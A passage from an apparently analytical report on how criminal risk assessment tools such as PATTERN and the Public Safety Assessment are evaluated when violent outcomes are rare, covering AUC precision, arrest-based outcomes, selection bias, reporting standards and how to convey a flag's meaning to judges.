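Minus found no systematic difference in AUC estimates between samples with about the same number of events but different event rates. For example, 50,000 people at a rate of 0.92% and 100,000 at 0.46% both have about 460 events. This suggests that a low rate does not itself make the estimates worse. With fewer than 200 events, though, the estimated AUC was often wrong by more than .1. The typical width of the confidence intervals fell from about .04 with 460 events to .02 with 1,837, as expected if precision depends on the square root of the number of events.

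Some of the problems in the smallest samples came from fitting the models. With 23 or 46 events and 149 predictors, logistic regression had an average AUC below .6 on new people because it had fitted chance patterns in its sample. PATTERN's points are fixed in advance, so retesting it on a small group involves sampling error but not the added instability of fitting a model.

The 2025 version also concludes, more generally, that the AUC becomes unreliable when the smaller class has too few people, whatever the event rate. The reliability of sensitivity depends on the number of events, and the reliability of the false positive rate depends on the number of non-events. PPV and accuracy depend on the event rate even in large samples, as their formulas imply.

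Adhikari, Normand and colleagues (2021) warned in *Revisiting performance metrics for prediction with rare outcomes* that the AUC can be misleading when outcomes are rare. According to Minus, they found models with a high AUC that caught very few positives at the most accurate cutoff. That is a good reason to report sensitivity as well, but it doesn't show that the AUC was wrong, because the most accurate cutoff for a rare outcome usually flags almost nobody, even if the ranking is good.

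### Uncertainty in the error rates

The precision of an error rate depends on the size of its denominator. The table gives 95% intervals for the women's violent scale over three years, calculated with Wilson's method, which works well with small counts.

| Measure | Count | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PPV, high level only | 12 of 56 | 21% | 13–34% |
| PPV, medium and high | 69 of 389 | 18% | 14–22% |
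| Sensitivity, medium and high | 69 of 285 | 24% | 20–30% |
| False positive rate, medium and high | 320 of 4,872 | 6.6% | 5.9–7.3% |

The PPV at the high level is imprecise because it depends on only 56 women, whereas the false positive rate is based on thousands of negatives. At the medium level, 17% of women had a violent rearrest, with an interval of 13% to 22%, so the data don't show that women at the high level were more likely to have a violent rearrest than women at the medium level.

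Pretrial studies have the same difficulty. In Fulton County, 21.6% of the people with a violence score of 5 or 6 had a violent arrest, just above the 20% that Pollanen proposes as a minimum for high-confidence detention decisions. The interval is about 18% to 26%, so the true rate could be above or below that minimum. In Thurston County, with 13 arrests among 74 people, the interval is 11% to 28%.

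Small groups can produce meaningless results. Only one of the 96 Asian women in the PATTERN data had a violent rearrest, and she was at the low risk level, so the scale's measured miss rate for Asian women is 100%.

### How many events a validation needs

A common rule of thumb in medical statistics is to validate a model on data with at least 100 events, and preferably 200 or more. It comes from *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (2016), by Collins, Ogundimu and Altman. Riley and colleagues, in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model with a binary outcome* (2021), instead calculate the number from the precision the researchers want. The older rule of ten events per predictor is for building a model, not for testing a finished scale.

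The formulas above show how precisely AUC and sensitivity can be estimated from different numbers of events. The table assumes an AUC of .76 and a sensitivity of 50%, the value at which estimates of sensitivity are least precise.

| Desired margin of error | Events needed for AUC | Events needed for sensitivity | People needed for sensitivity at a 3% base rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ±.10 | 30 | 96 | 3,200 |
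| ±.05 | 121 | 384 | 12,800 |
| ±.03 | 336 | 1,067 | 35,600 |

With 100 events, a study can estimate the AUC fairly well but sensitivity only to within about ten percentage points. To estimate its tool's miss rate to within five points, a county would need data on nearly 13,000 released defendants. A small county might have to combine many years of cases, during which its police, judges and laws could change.

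The requirement applies separately to each group a study compares. Over three years, 92 white women, 87 Black women, 77 Hispanic women, 28 Native American women and one Asian woman had a violent rearrest, so none of the five groups reached 100 events. Even with so few events, a large difference can be clear. The scale missed 87% of the white women who had a violent rearrest (interval 79% to 92%) and 56% of the Black women who did (46% to 66%). The study could easily have failed to detect a difference of ten points.

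### Arrest as a substitute for violence

Larger samples don't correct errors in what the records count. Some people commit violent offenses without being caught, and police sometimes arrest people who did nothing violent.

Researchers often treat arrests for violence as a fairer measure than arrests in general, because police have less discretion over whether to pursue a robbery than a drug offense. Fogliato and colleagues examined this in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), using police reports of violent offenses from 16 states. The chance of arrest varied widely by place and type of offense. It also differed between black and white offenders, but the size and direction of the gap depended on the circumstances of the crime. No single adjustment could therefore turn arrest rates into rates of violence. Their data also omit offenses never reported to the police.

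When the outcome is rare, even a few false records can make up a large share of the recorded positives. Suppose 300 of 10,000 people commit a violent offense and all 300 have an arrest for it on record. Another 97 people, 1% of the remaining 9,700, have a violent arrest on their record by mistake. These mistakes make up 24% of the recorded positives. With the same 1% error rate and a base rate of 30%, they would make up only 2%.

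Suppose a tool has an AUC of .77, correctly flags half of the people who are really violent and wrongly flags 14.8% of the others. Its measured results depend on whose records are wrong.

| | True result | Mistakes unrelated to the score | All mistakes among flagged people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recorded positives | 300 | 397 | 397 |
| Recorded positives with a flag | 150 | 164 | 247 |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 41% | 62% |
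| PPV | 9.5% | 10.4% | 15.6% |

If the mistakes are unrelated to the score, the tool seems to miss more violence than it does, and the measured AUC falls to .70 because the 97 people with false records outrank a random negative only half the time. If all the mistakes fall on flagged people, the tool looks better than it is on both measures. This second case is extreme, but people with long records, which raise risk scores, may well attract more police attention.

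Unrecorded violence has a different effect. If half of the 300 violent people are never arrested, regardless of their scores, the measured sensitivity stays at 50% and the AUC hardly changes. But the PPV falls from 9.5% to 4.7%, because violent people who were flagged but never arrested count as false positives. A PPV based on arrests can therefore overstate or understate the PPV for violence, and we can't tell which from the arrest data alone.

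The National Institute of Justice acknowledges concerns about using arrests to measure reoffending. In 2023, the Bureau of Prisons began working with the University of California, Berkeley, to develop a measure of reconviction, but the 2024 report gave no date for the results. Counting only convictions would remove some mistaken arrests, but it would also leave out violent people whose cases prosecutors dropped. It would also make the outcome rarer, so the same margin of error would require a larger sample.

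### People who were never released

Pretrial studies include only people judges released, so the base rate they report may be too low for defendants as a whole. Pollanen considers this the strongest objection to the argument that high-risk flags can't be accurate enough, and gives three replies.

A judge needs to know how likely a defendant is to be violent if released. The rate among released people estimates this only for people like those whom judges released, and the judge also has to decide about the others. Pollanen accepts that the rate for all defendants may be higher, which would lower the likelihood ratio a tool needs. A calculation based on the observed rate would then make tools look further from the target than they are, so the analysis would be less conservative, contrary to Pollanen's claim.

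Another reply is that the effect is too small to matter. Pollanen supports this with the small increase in violent crime that Dobbie, Goldin and Yang found. But they measured the effect of releasing borderline defendants, so their result is weak evidence about those whom almost any judge would detain. Pollanen's calculation with a doubled base rate is more persuasive, and one can extend it. Suppose 40% of defendants stay in jail, about the share in Fulton County, and 3% of those released have a violent arrest. For half of the flags to be right with a likelihood ratio of 4, the base rate for all defendants would have to be 20%. That would mean that more than 45% of the detained defendants would have had a violent arrest if released, which is hard to believe.

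The objection is much stronger against Pollanen's 20% minimum. With the same likelihood ratio, a PPV of 20% requires a base rate of only 5.9%. The base rate would be that high if about 10% of the detained defendants would have had a violent arrest if released, which is quite plausible.

These calculations also hold the likelihood ratio fixed, although detention can change it too. Suppose a tool flags 1,000 of 10,000 defendants, and 20% of those flagged would have a violent arrest if released, compared with 3% of the others. Judges release everyone without a flag and detain half of those with one. They tend to detain those at higher risk, so 28% of the flagged people they detain would have had a violent arrest if released, compared with 12% of the flagged people they release.

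| | All defendants, if released | Released defendants only |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| Base rate | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| Sensitivity | 43% | 18% |
| PPV | 20% | 12% |
| Likelihood ratio | 5.1 | 3.8 |

A study of the released defendants would underestimate the tool's performance on every measure in the table. The bias could be smaller in a court where detention depends mostly on whether people can afford bail, but researchers would need to know how judges made their decisions to estimate the bias. Even the higher likelihood ratio in this example is far below the 20 needed for a PPV of 50%.

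Pollanen's last reply is that if the detained defendants really are much more dangerous, judges can already identify them without a tool, and if the tool can't do better than judges among released defendants, there is little reason to trust it for the others. But judges may have used the tool's scores when deciding whom to detain, in which case the scores helped them identify the dangerous defendants. Even if judges never saw the scores, as in the Fulton and Thurston studies, they had already removed the people they considered most dangerous from the data, so the remaining defendants don't allow a fair comparison between the judges and the tool. A tool could also add useful information to a judge's decision without being better than the judge.

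Prison data largely avoid this problem because most prisoners eventually leave. But a man who returns to prison for a drug offense two months after his release has little chance of a violent arrest in the community during the rest of the three-year follow-up. If he has no violent arrest during the three years, the PATTERN data count him as a negative. This probably happens more often among men with high scores, which would make the measured PPV lower than if everyone had stayed free for three years.

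Results for the next group, people released from prison between October 2019 and September 2020, will be harder to interpret. Some of them had PATTERN scores before release and may have left earlier because of those scores. The National Institute of Justice also says that the pandemic may have affected decisions about early release, and that the pandemic and the unrest of summer 2020 may have changed policing and arrests. Any of these changes could alter the AUC for this group, even if the scale works as well as before.

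## What an evaluation should report when the outcome is rare

Published evaluations of risk tools often omit the figures a reader needs to work out how many flags are wrong and how many cases the tool misses. Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022), in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, looked for evaluations of 11 tools that courts commonly use in sentencing. They found 36 studies, covering 597,665 people. Most of the studies reported only the AUC.

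### What evaluations report now

Sixteen of the 36 studies had more than 500 participants and no authors who had helped develop the tool. Their AUCs ranged from .57 to .75. Smaller studies and studies by a tool's own developers typically reported higher AUCs, so readers also need to know who did the evaluation.

An AUC doesn't show whether a tool predicts too many arrests, and only two of the 36 studies reported calibration, which does. Both reported it for the Static-99, the tool for predicting new sexual offenses. In one, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many new arrests as there were. In the other, the ratio was 1.3, but its interval ran from 0.87 to 1.96, so the predictions may have been about right.

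Newer methods haven't brought better reporting. Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning for violence prediction*, reviewed 38 studies of 40 models. Of these studies, 29 reported an AUC but only eight reported calibration. Three tested a model on people from another place or period, and the AUC fell each time. For one model of violent recidivism, it fell from .85 to .69. Half of the 40 models had fewer than ten events for each variable, which makes it easy for a model to fit chance patterns. In an extreme case, researchers used 67 variables to predict 26 events and reported an AUC of .91.

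Some evaluations of these tools are more informative. Those of the Public Safety Assessment in Fulton and Thurston counties report the AUC and the rate of violent arrest at each score, which is enough to calculate the PPV and miss rate at any cutoff. For PATTERN, the National Institute of Justice also publishes PPVs and miss rates, with an appendix that gives the counts for every risk level by sex, race and follow-up period. The institute does not publish predicted probabilities, confidence intervals for the PPVs and miss rates, or how bad it considers a false positive compared with a miss.

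### Where the recommendations conflict

The main reporting guidelines for prediction models come from medicine. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) updated a checklist from 2015. The original checklist responded to studies that left out information readers needed to judge a model, according to *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)* (2021).

Collins and colleagues ask developers who corrected for class imbalance, for example by oversampling, to say why and how they did it and to describe any recalibration afterwards. They also ask for confidence intervals and results for important subgroups. But they let researchers choose their own performance measures as long as they explain the choice, so a paper could follow their checklist without reporting a PPV.

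Reviewers use a companion tool, PROBAST, to judge whether a study's methods could have biased its results. Kozhevnikova and colleagues used the 2025 version, which covers machine learning. They looked for studies that had oversampled people with the outcome, had fewer than 20 events per variable, or had left out calibration or how well the model separated the two groups. They rated 31 of the 38 studies at high risk of bias. Fazel and colleagues, who used an earlier version, caution that its standards may be too strict for research on crime. For example, reviewers are supposed to object to predictors that overlap with the outcome, but past violence is an obvious predictor of future violence.

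Violence risk assessment has separate guidance, *Reporting guidance for violence risk assessment predictive validity studies* (2014), by Singh, Yang, Mulvey and others. The EQUATOR Network lists it in its registry of guidelines for health research. The 2024 PATTERN review cites neither this guidance nor TRIPOD.

In the 2013 guide, Singh had already recommended that studies report both calibration and how well a tool separates violent from non-violent people. But Singh counts the PPV as a measure of calibration, while Fazel and colleagues reserve the term for comparisons between predicted and observed risk. The PATTERN reviews report calibration by Singh's definition but not by the stricter one. The stricter definition is more useful, because a PPV of 18% can't show whether a forecast was accurate unless someone had forecast a figure to compare it with.

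The most important conflict is over measures that depend on a cutoff. Van Calster and colleagues warn that a model with wrong probabilities can do better on accuracy and similar measures than a model with the right ones. After examining 32 performance measures, they consider four things essential: the AUC, a calibration plot, a plot of the predicted risks of people with and without the outcome, and a measure of usefulness such as net benefit.

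For example, suppose each woman's predicted risk on the women's PATTERN scale is the observed rate for her level, and the cutoff is 10%. The scale then flags women at the medium and high levels, with an accuracy of 89.6% and a PPV of 18%. If someone halved every prediction, only the high level would still be above 10%. The predictions would be badly wrong, but accuracy would rise to 93.9% and the PPV to 21%. Net benefit would correctly fall, from 33 to 7, because a 10% cutoff means that a missed case is as bad as nine mistaken flags.

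Pollanen, however, wants reports to include this type of measure, namely the likelihood ratio, PPV and number needed to detain at the cutoff in use. Both recommendations make sense, but for different purposes. An agency that chose between models by their PPVs could pick the wrong one, while a judge who sees a flag needs to know how often that flag has been right. An evaluation should therefore report the PPV of the flag in use, and the agency should use net benefit to choose the model and cutoff.

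The number needed to detain adds little, because it is 1 divided by the PPV, with the extra assumption that detention prevents the violence. Singh points out that deciding how many detentions are acceptable is a moral question. Singh also describes a similar figure for people without a flag, the "number safely discharged", which is how many can be released for each one who is violent. For the women's PATTERN scale, it is 21, only four more than if the Bureau ignored the scale and treated every woman as low-risk.

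### A minimum set of results

An evaluation of a tool for a rare outcome should report the base rate, the definition of the outcome and the length of follow-up, because nobody can apply a PPV to another place or period without them. It should also say which records the researchers searched. Fazel and colleagues found that researchers in most American studies had access only to databases within one state, so they would wrongly count someone arrested in another state as a negative.

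An evaluation should report the number of events because it limits the precision of every result about positives. Only one of the 96 Asian women in the PATTERN data had a violent rearrest, yet the National Institute of Justice's review gives an AUC of .716 for them, with an interval of .618 to .813. That interval implies a standard error of about .05, but Hanley and McNeil's formula gives about .29. One woman's score can't show how much scores vary among Asian women who are rearrested, so the published interval probably reflects only the variation among the other 95. The review does warn readers about the single event, but the interval alone would make the estimate look reasonably precise.

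An evaluation should include the AUC because readers can use it to compare how well tools rank people in places with different base rates. The AUC needs a confidence interval so that readers don't overinterpret small differences. Some studies in the sentencing review gave no interval, so Fazel and colleagues had to estimate it from the numbers of people who did and did not reoffend.

An evaluation should also give the four counts (true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives) at every cutoff in use, so that readers can calculate measures the researchers left out. Counts also make mistakes easier to find. Berk and Sorenson's paper on partner violence gives the wrong miss rate, and readers can correct it only because the paper includes the table of counts.

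An evaluation should report the miss rate and PPV together, because an agency can usually improve either one while worsening the other by moving the cutoff.

An evaluation needs a calibration plot because decisions depend on how large a risk is, and the AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. Fazel and colleagues note that calibration also applies to tools that sort people into risk levels. If an agency tells judges that a "high" level means a 30% chance of rearrest, an evaluation can check whether about 30% of the people at that level were rearrested.

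An evaluation should report net benefit for a range of stated ratios of the harm of a false positive to the harm of a false negative. Every cutoff implies such a ratio, and people can debate it only if it is stated. The evaluation should also report net benefit at the same ratios for flagging no one and for flagging everyone, since a tool is worth using only if it does better than both. As Singh notes, an AUC above .5 doesn't show that a tool predicts violence better than the base rate alone.

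Finally, an evaluation should give results for each major group, because an overall figure may describe none of them well. The women's PATTERN scale has a PPV of 18% overall, but 28% for Black women (interval 21% to 36%) and 11% for white women (6% to 18%). The AUC is also higher for Black women, at .810 compared with .707 for white women. A case manager who assumed that 18% of flags were right would underestimate the share for Black women and overestimate it for white women.

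The list omits the likelihood ratio and the overall error rate because readers can calculate both from the counts. Including the overall error rate would also encourage readers to treat false positives and false negatives as equally bad.

### The women's PATTERN scale as a model report

Most of these results for the women's violent scale are public or can be calculated from the National Institute of Justice's appendix. The table uses the last assessment before release and a three-year follow-up. Ranges in parentheses are 95% confidence intervals.

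| Item | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | PATTERN 1.3, women's violent scale, from −11 to 30 points | Published |
| People | 5,157 women who left federal prison in fiscal 2019, scored afterwards from old records | Published |
| Outcome | New arrest for homicide, sexual assault, robbery, assault, weapons or other violence | Published |
| Base rate | 5.5% | Published |
| Base rate without weapons offenses | Missing | Needs separate counts |
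| Events | 285 | Published |
| AUC | .745 (.718–.772) | Published |
| Cutoff at 18 points (high) | 12 true positives, 44 false positives, 273 missed cases, 4,828 true negatives | Calculated |
| Cutoff at 12 points (current) | 69 true positives, 320 false positives, 216 missed cases, 4,552 true negatives | Calculated |
| Cutoff at 2 points (low) | 240 true positives, 2,499 false positives, 45 missed cases, 2,373 true negatives | Calculated |
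| Miss rate at current cutoff | 76% (70–80%) | Published; interval calculated |
| PPV at current cutoff | 18% (14–22%) | Published; interval calculated |
| Calibration plot | Missing | Needs predicted probabilities |
| Scores of women with and without a violent rearrest | Missing, except by risk level | Needs counts for each score |
| Chosen cost ratio | Missing | Needs a policy decision |
| Net benefit if a miss is as bad as 10 mistaken flags | Current cutoff 37, no one 0, everyone −202 | Calculated |
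| Net benefit if a miss is as bad as 20 mistaken flags | Current cutoff 53, no one 0, everyone 41 | Calculated |
| Events by group | White 92, Black 87, Hispanic 77, Native American 28, Asian 1 | Calculated |
| Miss rate by group | White 87%, Black 56%, Hispanic 87%, Native American 68%, Asian 100% | Published |
| PPV by group | White 11%, Black 28%, Hispanic 12%, Native American 17%, Asian 0% | Published |

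Several of the gaps would be easy to fill. The scale has 42 possible scores, so a one-page table could list how many women with each score had a violent rearrest and how many didn't. The table would show how the two groups' scores overlap and what would happen if the Bureau moved the cutoff by a point or two. It doesn't seem to raise a new privacy problem, since the appendix already includes cells with a single person.

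To check calibration, the National Institute of Justice could use the rates at each risk level among people released in one year to forecast the rates among people released the next year. Its existing tests compare women from different groups who have the same score, so they can't show whether the risk for everyone has gone up or down.

However, no further analysis of the data can supply the cost ratio. The Attorney General or the Bureau would have to say how many women they are willing to deny the extra credits for each one who goes on to have a violent arrest.

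### Telling decision-makers what a flag means

A full evaluation is useful to researchers and policymakers, but a judge or case manager may see only a label such as "high risk". The risk behind such labels varies widely. COMPAS's high-risk label was right 47% of the time in Broward County, while the Public Safety Assessment's violence flag was right 9% of the time in Bernalillo County. These figures cover different periods and use different definitions of violence, details that the labels also leave out.

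Numbers are clearer than labels, but their format can change decisions. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether they would discharge a hypothetical patient. Of the clinicians who read that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing an act of violence, 21% refused. Of those who read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit one, 41% refused. The risk was the same, but the second format may have made the violent patients easier to picture.

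People generally chose to commit a patient described as having a 26% probability of violence but to release one described as having a 74% probability of no violence, even though the risk is the same. Scurich and John (2012) reported this in *The Effect of Framing Actuarial Risk Probabilities on Involuntary Civil Commitment Decisions*.

These results complicate the common advice to use natural frequencies, which are counts of people in place of percentages. For the women's PATTERN scale, the counts would be that out of 1,000 women, 55 have a violent rearrest, and the scale flags 13 of them and 62 of the others, so about 13 of 75 flags are right. *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2017) combined results from 35 articles and found that about 24% of people got the right answer to this kind of problem with natural frequencies, compared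 with 4% with probabilities. Because about three-quarters still got it wrong with natural frequencies, it is better to print the PPV than to expect a judge to work it out.

Pollanen proposes that risk reports include a warning for judges. It would give the number needed to detain and explain that the flag is right about one time in nine (11%). It would also explain that the flag does not mean the defendant will be violent, and that 11% is well below "more likely than not".

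This warning would be a clear improvement on the label alone, but its figures assume a base rate of 3% and a likelihood ratio of 4, which may not fit the court that uses the report. It also leaves out the risk for people without a flag, so a judge can't tell whether the flag makes much difference. At a base rate of 3%, a flagged defendant's risk of 11% is nearly four times the average.

The comparison with "more likely than not" might also mislead, because it suggests that judges need a risk above 50% before they act. In *Judicial Decision Thresholds for Violence Risk Management*, Monahan and Silver (2003) asked judges for the lowest risk of violence at which they would approve a short-term psychiatric commitment. The judges typically chose a group in which 26% of patients had been violent. Judges might answer differently about pretrial detention, but the study is a reason not to assume that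 their threshold is 50%.

A better statement would use local results, give both outcomes and include people without a flag. In Bernalillo County, it could read: "Of every 100 people with this flag, about 9 had a new violent arrest before their case ended and 91 did not. Of every 100 people without it, about 4 had one and 96 did not." Giving both outcomes should reduce the framing effect that Scurich and John found, but a court could test this by showing its judges the same hypothetical cases with different versions of the statement.
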